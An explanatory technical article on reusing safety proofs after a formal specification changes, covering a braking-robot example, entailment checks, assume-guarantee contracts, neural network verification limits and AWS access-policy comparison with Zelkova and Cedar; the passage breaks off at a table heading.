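# Incremental re-verification and proof repair after an AI safety specification changes

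## What a verified safety claim consists of and what an amendment unsettles

Incremental re-verification means reusing an existing correctness proof after a change to something the proof depends on. Proof repair is the related task of fixing a machine-checked proof that the checker no longer accepts. Both were developed for ordinary software and hardware, where requirements change often and writing a new proof from scratch takes a lot of work. An AI system with a safety proof has the same problem. Someone will eventually amend the written rule that defines "safe", and the system's operators will need to know whether the old proof covers all of the new rule, covers part of it, or is of no use.

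### Policy, world model, specification

The framework of "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), gives a convenient anatomy of such a proof. The AI system itself appears as a policy π, a decision rule that maps observations to actions. Around it stand a world model m, which describes mathematically how the environment responds to those actions, and a specification φ, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier is the program that checks whether policy and world model together satisfy the specification. Ideally it leaves behind a certificate, a stored object from which a separate checker can confirm the result. The claim to prove is then

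(π, m) ⊨ φ

or in words: policy plus world model satisfies specification.

In the paper's formal definition, φ gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover testing, however elaborate. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero.

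A safety proof holds only within the environment model m. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write the claim as π ⊨ φ and leave the environment implicit, which is harmless as shorthand but makes the model easy to forget. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a flawless proof supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.37.

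### A robot that has to stop in time

Suppose a robot moves along a line with position p, velocity v and an acceleration a that can be set anywhere between −1 and 1. The specification requires p > 2 at every moment. When the robot is moving left, it travels a further v²/2 before stopping, even under the hardest braking, so its stopping point is s = p − v²/2. When it is standing still or moving right, s is simply p. The policy can set any allowed acceleration while s is above 2.5. Once s falls to 2.5, it brakes fully by accelerating to the right at a = 1.

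Proving that p stays above 2 requires a stronger condition than p > 2, which can hold now and fail a moment later. A robot at p = 2.1 with v = −3 satisfies p > 2 but cannot brake in time. The condition s ≥ 2.5 is strong enough, provided it holds when the robot starts. While the robot moves left, s changes at the rate v(1 − a), and full braking makes that rate zero, so s stops falling at 2.5. While the robot moves right, s equals p and grows. If the robot comes to rest with s at exactly 2.5, the policy pushes it to the right. So s never drops below 2.5, and since p is never smaller than s, neither does p.

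The condition s ≥ 2.5 is an inductive invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it. It is also the certificate for this proof. Checking it takes three short arguments, one for each of those two properties and one showing that it implies p > 2. Finding it required the idea of looking at stopping points instead of positions, and the specification contains no hint of that.

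Most verification has the same gap between finding and checking. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find and easy to recognise, and they note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of the UK research agency ARIA, Ammann builds on this and wants AI systems to do the searching while the checker stays small and trusted. For conventional programs, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) identifies the search for supporting annotations, such as loop invariants, as the main burden of one common style of verification. It recommends language models as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that contains no AI. Checking can also be slow, for example when the certificate is itself a neural network and has to be checked with a neural network verifier.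 But since an invariant is usually harder to find than to check, it is worth keeping once somebody has found it.

### Three things that can change, and three amendments

Any part of (π, m) ⊨ φ can change. Retraining changes the policy. For example, a new version of the robot's software might start to brake only when s reaches 1.8. A discovery about the environment changes the world model, which can make the claim false even if the specification stays the same. The floor might turn out to be slippery, so that full braking yields an acceleration of only 0.5. A robot at p = 4.5 with v = −2 has s = 2.5 by the old formula and starts to brake, but it now needs a distance of 4 to stop and comes to rest at 0.5, well past the limit.

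A change of specification is different in kind. If the policy or the world model changes, the system may do new things, and every stored fact about its behaviour comes under suspicion. If only the specification changes, the system does exactly what it did before. Everything already proved about its behaviour remains true, and the open question is whether it is enough. That is the starting point from here on. An amendment is a change from an old specification to a new one; it tightens if it forbids more, loosens if it forbids less, and may do both at once. The robot gets three of them:

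- Amendment A lowers the limit to 1, so the new specification is p > 1.
- Amendment B raises the limit to 2.3.
- Amendment C raises the limit to 3.

Amendment A can be checked without re-examining the robot. Every behaviour that keeps p above 2 also keeps it above 1, so the old specification entails the new one. Any system that satisfies the old specification therefore satisfies the new one too.

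Amendment B does not follow from the old claim, because a robot that parks at p = 2.1 obeys the old rule and breaks the new one. But the certificate is stronger than the claim it was made for, and it can be used to prove B. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true, can check whether any values of p and v give s ≥ 2.5 and p ≤ 2.3. None do, so B holds. The residual obligation is the part of a new specification that existing proofs do not cover. For B it is this one line of arithmetic, since the arguments about the start and the motion do not involve the limit.

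Amendment B is easy to accommodate because the original design had slack. The engineers had to keep the robot above 2 and kept it at 2.5 or more. Had they set the braking threshold at 2.1, the old proof would have been just as valid, but amendment B would have required a new policy.

The invariant s ≥ 2.5 is too weak to prove amendment C. Asked for values with s ≥ 2.5 and p ≤ 3, the solver returns something like p = 2.7 and v = 0. This doesn't yet show that the policy violates C, because the robot might never actually stand at 2.7, but a run of the system does. If the robot starts at rest at p = 6.5 and accelerates left at the full rate for two units of time, it reaches p = 4.5 with v = −2, and s reaches 2.5. The policy then brakes, but the robot passes 3 at speed 1 and stops at 2.5. Since the old policy violates the new rule, no proof can show that it satisfies C. The braking threshold has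 to move above 3, so both the policy and the proof need repair.

### When the verifier cannot tell

The set of all states with s ≥ 2.5 is an over-approximation, which means it contains every state that the robot can reach and possibly some that it cannot. Verifiers work with such sets because the exact ones are usually too complicated to compute. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of the precision this can lose. A network takes two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and then z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation, a method that takes very little computation, tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. It puts y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, but does not track that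 they depend on the same inputs, so it puts z between −4 and 4.

The method can prove that the network satisfies the specification z < 5. If an amendment tightens the limit to 3, the network still satisfies the specification, but the method can no longer prove it, so the verdict changes from "proved" to "unknown". If the limit is tightened again to 1, the network violates the specification, and the verdict is still "unknown".

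Interval propagation is sound, meaning that whatever it declares safe is safe under the stated model, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. The standard method is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases whenever the limits are too loose and recomputes them for each case. For networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, the verification problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases makes branch-and-bound take exponential time. Complete verifiers therefore run with a time limit, and they too return "unknown" when it runs out.

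Even if a method is sound in this sense, the program that implements it can have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The winning tool had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-place tool had 94, and an early-stage entrant had 955. Tools must support a "violated" verdict with a counterexample that the organisers can run, but they do not yet have to support a "proved" verdict with a certificate, which the organisers name as a long-term goal. Until certificates are required, outsiders have to take many such proofs on trust, and there may be nothing stored to reuse after an amendment.

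### What has been verified so far

The contest problems most similar to the robot are small neural controllers. One benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each of its networks combines the certificate, policy and dynamics, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to show that, throughout a bounded state space, the certificate respects the safety constraint and the motion preserves it. The robot's invariant had to meet the same conditions. A benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor uses a network with 275 parameters, and a well-known one on aircraft collision avoidance uses 13,000.

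The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the tools did not necessarily answer every question about it. The questions are also narrow, such as whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can alter its label. Even much smaller classifiers cause difficulty. The winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 such questions about six classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify, and it ran out of time on 2,994. For the worst network, it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the questions. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are particularly hard to verify. One benchmark consists of two transformers that classify images, and the people who proposed it shrank both to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters for this reason. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that memory is also a limit, because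 the standard methods need the weights and the matrices of bounds to fit on a single graphics processor.

Verification of ordinary software has gone much further, most recently with the help of AI. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title, which averages nearly 1.5 million lines per library. These proofs are about the libraries, though, not the frontier model that wrote them.

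Frontier language models themselves seem to have no existing safety proof that an amendment could unsettle. No work from 2026 appears to prove a safety specification for a whole frontier model, and several papers from that year explain why this is hard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that for some rules about outputs, no filter can separate permitted from forbidden text exactly, but it adds that proving a property of one particular system is a different and often feasible task. The number of possible inputs is a more pressing difficulty than this theoretical limit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case.

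Researchers have therefore proved narrower claims. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt and compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. This works on current models, but it shows only that a model is at least that dangerous, and a safety proof would need an upper bound. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, study classifiers that flag toxic text, the largest of them built on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. They verify only the last step, where the classifier turns its internal representation of a text into a score. They drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and checked whether the classifier flags every point inside. In every configuration, it failed to flag some point. Such a box is again an over-approximation, so the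 unflagged point may not correspond to any text. The same doubt arose with p = 2.7 under amendment C, but here nobody can turn the point back into a prompt and settle the question by running it.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds real progress in monitors that check a language-model agent's behaviour against temporal rules while it runs, but lists scalability among the open problems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, asks for structured arguments from evidence, a weaker standard than proof, and calls even those an "aspirational north star". ARIA originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA (2025) also widened the programme's toolkit from the control of physical systems to software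 and hardware. The £18 million once meant for fine-tuning AI models now goes into verification tools, largely for checking the code, chip designs and controllers that AI systems produce.

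## When the old specification already implies the new one

For a system that has a safety proof, the least work an amendment can cause is a comparison of two specifications in which the system itself plays no part. One specification entails another if every behaviour that satisfies the first satisfies the second. This gives the basic rule for reuse:

if (π, m) ⊨ φ, and φ entails φ′, then (π, m) ⊨ φ′.

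Everything the system can do lies inside the set of behaviours that φ accepts, and that set lies inside the set that φ′ accepts.

A solver checks entailment by searching for a counterexample, something that satisfies φ but violates φ′. For amendment A, it looks for a position with p > 2 and p ≤ 1 and finds none. The query does not involve the policy, the certificate or the world model, so it would be just as easy if the controller had two million parameters. For amendment C, the solver looks for p > 2 and p ≤ 3 and returns, say, p = 2.5. This shows only that some conceivable robot obeys the old rule and breaks the new one.

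### Using the world model

It is enough for φ′ to accept every behaviour that the world model m allows and φ accepts. The operator does not need φ to entail φ′ over all conceivable behaviours, because the old proof concerned only behaviours that m allows.

Suppose a new rule requires that the robot, whenever it moves left, can still stop before it reaches 2. In the earlier notation, the stopping point s = p − v²/2 must stay above 2. The old rule, p > 2, implies this because the world model limits acceleration to 1. If s ever fell to 2 or below, even full braking would carry the robot to 2 or beyond, and it would break the old rule a little later. So every run the model allows that keeps p above 2 forever also keeps s above 2, and the old proof covers the new rule. Without the acceleration limit, the old rule would not imply the new one, since a robot with unlimited brakes could speed towards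 2 and stop abruptly at 2.1.

The conclusion now depends on the brakes. If engineers fit stronger brakes that allow an acceleration of 2, a robot at p = 3 with v = −1.8 can stop at 2.19 and obey the old rule, but it violates the new one because p − v²/2 is 1.38. An entailment that relies on the world model therefore needs rechecking whenever the model changes, even if the change is an improvement.

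### The covered part and the residual obligation

Most specifications are lists of clauses joined by "and", so an operator can check an amended one clause by clause. Suppose an amendment lowers the robot's position limit to 1 and adds a speed limit of 3. The old specification entails the position clause, so that clause is covered and the speed clause is the residual obligation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a similar query for finding redundant requirements, in which a solver looks for a way to violate one requirement while all the others hold. If no such way exists, the requirement is redundant, and the solver can also return an "unsat core", a subset of the other requirements that is enough to imply it. After an amendment, such a core would show which old clauses imply each covered clause.

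The comparison should test each new clause against all the old ones together. Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, reorganised the requirements for an aircraft engine controller and compared 30 of them with their earlier versions. In 24 cases the two versions were equivalent. In the other six the new version entailed the old, so a proof of the old version would not establish the new one. The old requirements had each contained one part of the control objectives, such as settling time or overshoot, and the new ones contained all of them. Each new requirement was therefore stronger than the single old one it was compared with, although the authors judge that the required behaviour is the same overall.

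Even when the old specification does not entail a new clause, the system does not need a full re-verification. It satisfies φ, so any violation of φ′ must be a behaviour that φ accepts and φ′ forbids. For amendment C, that means a run that stays above 2 but at some point reaches 3 or below. The verifier can therefore ignore everything outside the band between 2 and 3. The old certificate, s ≥ 2.5, narrows the search further, to positions between 2.5 and 3 with leftward speeds of at most 1.

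This limits where the verifier has to look, but the remaining problem can still be hard or, as with C, impossible. The robot's run from 6.5, which ends at 2.5, enters the band, so no proof can exclude it. The number of open clauses is also a poor guide to the effort required. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), automation proved 14 of the 18 conditions for a sample program, and at least one of the remaining four was a general mathematical fact that an SMT solver could not prove.

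Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Model Checking*, built this bookkeeping into the verifier. Their tool returns a condition under which the specification holds, and a later run checks only the rest. In one of their examples, one branch of a program counts to a million, and the other multiplies 5 by 6 and asserts that the result is at least 5. The first analysis proves the counting branch but cannot handle products of variables, so it reports the multiplication as unchecked. A second analysis, which tracks concrete values, then checks the multiplication easily. On its own, it would have had to step through the loop a million times. The specification stayed the same in this example, but a stored condition would also remain valid for any clause that an amendment leaves unchanged.

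### What the comparison costs

How long an entailment check takes depends on the language of the specifications. In propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", the problem is coNP-complete, as Chodil and Kučera (2025) recall in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Fifty yes-or-no conditions have about 10¹⁵ combinations, although solvers rarely have to check them all.

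Safety rules usually concern time as well. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes infinite runs using the operators □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ○ for "at the next step" and U for "until". The robot's original rule is □(p > 2), and □(alarm ⇒ ◇stopped) requires the robot to be stopped at the time of each alarm or at some later point. Entailment in LTL is PSPACE-complete, so it can be checked with polynomial memory, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. Bauland, Schneider and colleagues (2008), in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic*, credit this result to Sistla and Clarke, who also found in 1985 that the problem is easier for some sets of operators. Specifications that use only "always" and "eventually", or only "next", have no higher worst-case complexity than propositional ones, according to *Modal Fragments* (2026). The full logic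 remains PSPACE-complete even with just one variable.

The robot's queries are polynomial inequalities over real numbers, which a solver can also decide using polynomial memory. Full first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" over arbitrary domains, is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of specifications written in it, though many pairs are easy.

Real-time rules such as "stop within 2 seconds of an alarm" need another extension, metric temporal logic. Srivathsan and Vishwanath (2026) note in *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* that it is undecidable over infinite runs. If specifications exclude exact delays, such as "exactly 2 seconds later", the problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, and so harder than for LTL.

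Checking whether the old specification implies the new one is sometimes harder than verifying the system again. Dalrymple and colleagues mention PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.01", as a possible language for AI safety specifications. Chodil and Kučera proved that satisfiability and validity in PCTL are highly undecidable, yet tools routinely check finite probabilistic models against PCTL formulas. An operator with a small model and a complicated PCTL amendment should therefore verify the system again.

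For LTL, worst-case theory does not favour either task. Rybakov and Shkatov (2017), in *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables*, point out that checking a system is PSPACE-complete too. In practice, the difference comes from the system's size. The standard method for checking a system takes time proportional to its number of states, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with formula length. An entailment check has no system states to go through, but its formula is longer because it contains both specifications. It saves time when the system is large and the specifications are short, as with a neural controller and a one-line rule, or with the access policies of a cloud service. With a small system and two lists of 200 clauses, comparing all 40,000 pairs could easily take longer than a new proof.

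It is often hard to predict whether checking entailment or re-verifying the system will be faster. *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry* (2019) handles similar uncertainty for changed code with a time limit. If the tool has not shown by then that the old and new versions are equivalent, it treats them as different and starts the tests. The same policy is safe for specifications, because treating an unfinished check as "not entailed" wastes some time but never lets an unsafe system pass.

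Translating specifications into a simpler language also saves effort, but it misses some entailments. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the detailed terms in their requirements with true-or-false variables so that their comparison tool could read them. After this kind of translation, p > 2 and p > 1 become two unrelated variables, so amendment A no longer follows. A finding that an entailment holds is still reliable as long as different terms never share a variable.

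### Contracts with the environment

Many specifications apply only under certain conditions. An assume-guarantee contract makes these conditions explicit as a pair (A, G), where A describes what a component assumes about its surroundings and G what it guarantees whenever A holds. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so every component that meets the refining contract also meets the other. For the old proof to carry over, the old contract must therefore refine the new one. If the new contract refines the old one instead, it is at least as strict, and the existing system may fail it.

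Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the exact condition for (A, G) to refine (A′, G′):

A′ ⇒ A, and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′).

The formula G ∨ ¬A means "either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed". The right-hand condition is ordinary entailment between the two specifications, and it is all the old proof needs. The condition A′ ⇒ A also ensures that the component still works in every environment the new contract allows.

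Suppose a braking contract requires the car to stop at least 2 metres short of every obstacle, assuming that every obstacle comes into view at least 10 metres away. Changing the 10 to 20 makes the contract weaker, even though it sounds more demanding, because the number belongs to the assumption. The old proof therefore covers the new contract in full, but the new contract no longer requires the car to stop if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead.

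If the amendment also raises the clearance from 2 metres to 3, neither contract entails the other, even though both numbers have gone up. The residual obligation is to prove the extra metre of clearance when every obstacle comes into view at 20 metres or more. The new contract no longer covers obstacles that appear between 10 and 20 metres, and the reuse check does not detect this loss. To find it, the operator also has to check whether the new contract entails the old one.

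Strengthening an assumption can be a reasonable choice. In the emergency-braking example of Narter and colleagues, the car must stop in urgent conditions and slow down in warning conditions. An earlier version assumed that each condition would keep clearing, but not that both would be clear at the same time. Traffic could satisfy this by alternating between the two forever, and the car would never get to move. The new version assumes that the road is repeatedly clear of both at once. The car can now guarantee that it will keep moving, but the guarantee no longer applies in traffic that alternates forever.

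The same algebra can compute what a missing component must do. The "quotient" of a target contract by an existing component's contract is the least demanding contract the missing component can meet for the two together to reach the target. In the braking example, the car's next speed must not exceed d − 1 metres per second, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The vehicle follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second, so it is enough for the supervisor that issues them to command at most d − 1.5. Exact results can fall outside GR(1), the fragment of LTL that the tool works in, so the tool computes sound approximations and may fail to confirm a refinement that holds.

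### Reusing a proved number

Suppose a specification limits the probability of harm during one mission to 0.01, and a verifier has proved that the probability is at most 0.0004. If an amendment tightens the limit to 0.001, the existing proof is still enough, even though the old specification does not entail the new one. Suppose the amendment also adds a second hazard, and a separate analysis bounds its probability at 0.0003. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two events happens is at most 0.0004 + 0.0003 = 0.0007, whether or not they are independent, which is within the new limit.

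If the operator had stored only the word "pass", checking the tighter limit would require a new analysis of the original hazard, because a pass at 0.01 shows only that the probability is at most 0.01. The robot's operators would have the same problem if they recorded only that p > 2, instead of the stronger fact that p ≥ 2.5, which directly implies amendment B.

The sum is valid only if both numbers are proved upper bounds for the same policy, world model and period. Over ten missions, for example, the union bound gives 0.007, well above 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues also call a system guaranteed safe if it has an estimate that converges to a bound as computation increases, but such an estimate may be too low when the operator reads it. Errors in the world model can also add to the probability of harm. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of 1,000 steps, they add at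 most 1,000ε, so the remaining margin of 0.0003 allows an ε of at most 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### Entailments that hold for the wrong reason

A contradictory specification entails every other specification. Suppose one clause requires the robot to stay above 2 at all times and another requires it to visit a charging point at 1. No run satisfies both, so a solver searching for a run that satisfies them but violates a new rule will find nothing, whatever the new rule is.

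The reuse rule is still sound when the old specification contradicts itself, because no system that does anything can satisfy such a specification, so a sound verifier would not have passed it. The danger is greater when the contradiction is in the assumptions of a contract or in the world model. If the assumption A can never hold, every system satisfies "A implies G", so the verifier correctly reports success, and every later check that keeps A also passes. To guard against this, the operator should use the solver to find at least one behaviour that satisfies the old specification, its assumptions and the world model together before relying on the old result.

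A single clause can also be empty, meaning that it applies to no request. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reports that 12 of 113 clauses denying access requests were empty. One of them restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. A deliberate test used informal names in the clauses, such as "stock refill notifications" for the system's stockRefillRequest. All six resulting clauses were empty, and the soundness check certified them all. An entailment check given the set of existing requests would likewise report such clauses as covered. The paper's remedy is to also check that each clause applies to at least one request.

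A difference in names can hide a real entailment if the solver doesn't know that the names mean the same thing. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (Bernabei and Pugliese, 2026) describes a system that may send a message only after an action named Encryptor. After an update, the same step appears as CryptoEngine. The solver treats the names as unrelated, so it can't derive the new rule from the old one. Adding a statement that the two names mean the same thing restores the entailment, but the safety claim then depends on that statement.

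Bernabei and Pugliese infer such correspondences from the actions that come just before and after each action in recorded runs. They treat the results only as candidates, because the method cannot distinguish a system that always produces the sequence baaaaac from one that always produces baaac. Even a correct correspondence can fail to preserve a rule. If one encryption step becomes two, "at the next step" refers to a different moment. Somebody therefore has to confirm both the correspondence and the translated rule before a proof relies on them. Somebody also has to check when a definition changes but the text stays the same, because the solver cannot detect that change.

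## Cloud access policies, where rules are amended and rechecked every day

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, compares specifications on a large scale. Its customers keep files and run programs on Amazon's computers and write access policies to control who may do what there. An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. Each request has a principal (the user or program that makes it), an action such as reading, a resource such as a file, and sometimes further details such as a network address. An authorization engine checks every request as it arrives. In the simplest case, with one access policy, the engine grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

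An access policy is therefore a specification of acceptable behaviour, and editing one is an amendment. Unlike the robot, the authorization engine enforces whatever policy is current, so an amendment changes the system's behaviour at once. A cautious administrator checks whether the old policy already allowed everything that the new one allows, or in other words, whether the new policy entails the old one. This is the reverse of the robot's check, where the old rule had to entail the new one. If the check succeeds, every proved fact of the form "no such request gets through" remains true. Tightening a policy can still make facts such as "the backup program can read the database" false, so preserving those requires the old policy to entail the new one.

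### One comparison, step by step

AWS makes these comparisons with a tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described in 2018. Their example concerns the files of a university course. The old access policy has two statements:

- Allow students to read `cs240/Exam.pdf`.
- Allow teaching assistants to read `cs240/Exam.pdf` and `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

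Somebody replaces it with a version that uses a wildcard, where the asterisk stands for any sequence of characters:

- Allow everybody to read `cs240/*`.
- Deny students `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

Zelkova translates each version into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. All the statements here concern reading, so two variables are enough, p for the principal and r for the resource:

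Old: (p = student ∧ r = Exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = Exam ∨ r = Answer))

New: (r begins with "cs240/") ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = Answer)

Each version's formula joins the allow statements with "or" and adds each deny statement with "and not". An SMT solver then looks for values that make New ∧ ¬Old true, that is, a request that the new version allows and the old one did not. It can find p = visitor, r = Answer. The author of the new version was presumably thinking of students and assistants, but "everybody" includes everyone else too. The reverse query, Old ∧ ¬New, has no solution, so the new version is strictly more permissive.

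Suppose the author now restricts the first statement to students and assistants. The solver can still find an assistant reading `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, because the wildcard covers every file in the folder. If the author replaces the wildcard with the two file names, neither query has a solution, which proves that the versions are equivalent for every possible principal and file, including those nobody thought to test.

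The translation has to handle edge cases. The pattern `ab*bc` becomes "begins with ab and ends with bc". The string "abc" meets both conditions because its only b counts twice, but it doesn't match the pattern, so Zelkova adds a clause to exclude it. In 2018 the tool reported only whether one access policy was less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Backes and colleagues listed showing the user an offending request as future work.

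### From a thousand solver calls a day to a billion

Wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, the same worst-case class as entailment in linear temporal logic, but it is fast in practice. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2020, Hadarean gave the same figure in *One-click formal methods* as a requirement for the service. Over five years, the load grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion by 2022.

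The worst cases are rare because most access policies contain only simple string conditions, but with this many calls they still occur. Every string that matches `ab*b*b*b` also matches `a*b*b*b`, but two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to determine this. AWS therefore runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. One is an in-house extension of Z3 for such patterns. It was the fastest on only 525 of a million queries that had a solution and on none of a million that had no solution, but the other solvers often never finish on the queries where it is fastest.

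If every solver runs out of time, the answer is "unknown", and the control that blocks public access to Amazon's S3 storage service treats the stored data as public. This is sound, but it can lock out legitimate users. It also means a solver upgrade can change the verdict on a policy nobody has edited. When AWS tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, some queries that used to finish timed out, so AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it.

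Few users can write a formal specification, so speed alone would not have brought many of them in. AWS first offered fixed questions, such as whether an access policy makes stored data public. Zelkova answers that question by comparing the customer's policy with a built-in one that describes anonymous access. In an AWS example, a customer who wants to keep one principal out writes a statement that allows everyone except that principal. The statement opens the data to almost the whole world, and the check flags it. Users of a fixed question still rely on a specification, because somebody has to decide what "public" means. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zelkova's definition includes a threshold on the number of internet addresses that have access.

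IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019 for its Identity and Access Management (IAM) permission system, requires less of the user. It lists who has access and leaves the user to judge whether they should. Listing individual requests is impractical because there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues solved this problem in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* by starting with broad descriptions and working towards narrower ones.

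Suppose an access policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The algorithm starts with "any network, any organisation" and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows some request that no narrower description covers. It doesn't, so the algorithm checks the four descriptions that fix one value. It keeps "network A" because the policy allows requests from that network by organisations not named in the policy, and it keeps "organisation 2" for the corresponding reason. It rejects "network B" and "organisation 1" as too broad, then checks and keeps the only remaining combination, network B with organisation 1. These six checks produce three findings, whereas checking every combination would have taken nine checks and produced five findings.

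The findings over-approximate the requests that the access policy allows. For example, "Organisation 2" also covers requests from network B, which the policy denies. But every allowed request falls under some finding, so an administrator who accepts all three has accepted everything the policy allows. In a test on 165 of the more complicated access policies in use, the algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one.

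Access Analyzer runs this analysis again whenever an access policy changes, rather than repairing the previous result. Only the administrator's work carries over, since they can archive findings that reflect intended access and concentrate on those that remain active.

In November 2023 AWS also let customers directly compare the old and new versions of a policy. Its *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams approve conforming changes automatically and inspect the rest. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version omits the tag condition, so the check fails. A software team can run the check on every proposed edit before deployment and have the result appear as a comment in the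 code review. AWS charges for each such check, according to its *Checks for validating policies*.

### When several access policies apply at once

A request may depend on several policy documents, so comparing one document with its earlier version is not always enough. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the documents can't be checked separately and the answers then combined. Suppose a program called Ace in account 111 requests photos that belong to account 222, and Ace's own access policy allows this. If the photos have no access policy, the engine refuses the request. If the photos' policy grants access to account 111 as a whole, the engine allows the request, because the account has passed its permission on to Ace. Separate checks give "yes" for Ace's side and "no" for the photos' side in both cases, since the grant names the account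 and not Ace, so no rule for combining these answers can be right in both.

Their tool models the whole authorization engine and evaluates the photos' access policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. They tested the model against the real engine on about 1,500 combinations and found no disagreement, though the tests revealed two gaps in Amazon's public documentation. The tool answers 99 per cent of requests within 349 milliseconds. One group inside Amazon uses it before changing organisation-wide rules, to confirm that the new rules permit nothing forbidden and do not block access that applications need. The tool reuses cached formulas for individual access policies but solves the combined query afresh.

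### Cedar, a language designed for comparison

AWS had to fit Zelkova to an existing permission language. Cedar, a newer open-source language for access policies, is easier to analyse because its designers left out general loops and anything that changes stored data. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that these limits allow a sound and complete translation into formulas in a decidable logic. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete. Because Cedar's is also complete, any difference reported between two versions of a policy corresponds to a request on which they differ.

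Cedar allows groups inside other groups, but never in a circle. For the analysis to be complete, the translation must include this restriction. Otherwise, a solver could report a difference that can't occur, based on a request in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Stating the restriction for all possible groups would require "for all", which can leave a solver without an answer, so Cedar's translation states it only for the finitely many users, groups and resources that the access policies can refer to. On the sample applications of Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

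A comparison has four possible outcomes, and each preserves different facts about the old version:

| Outcome | What the new version allows | Proved facts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
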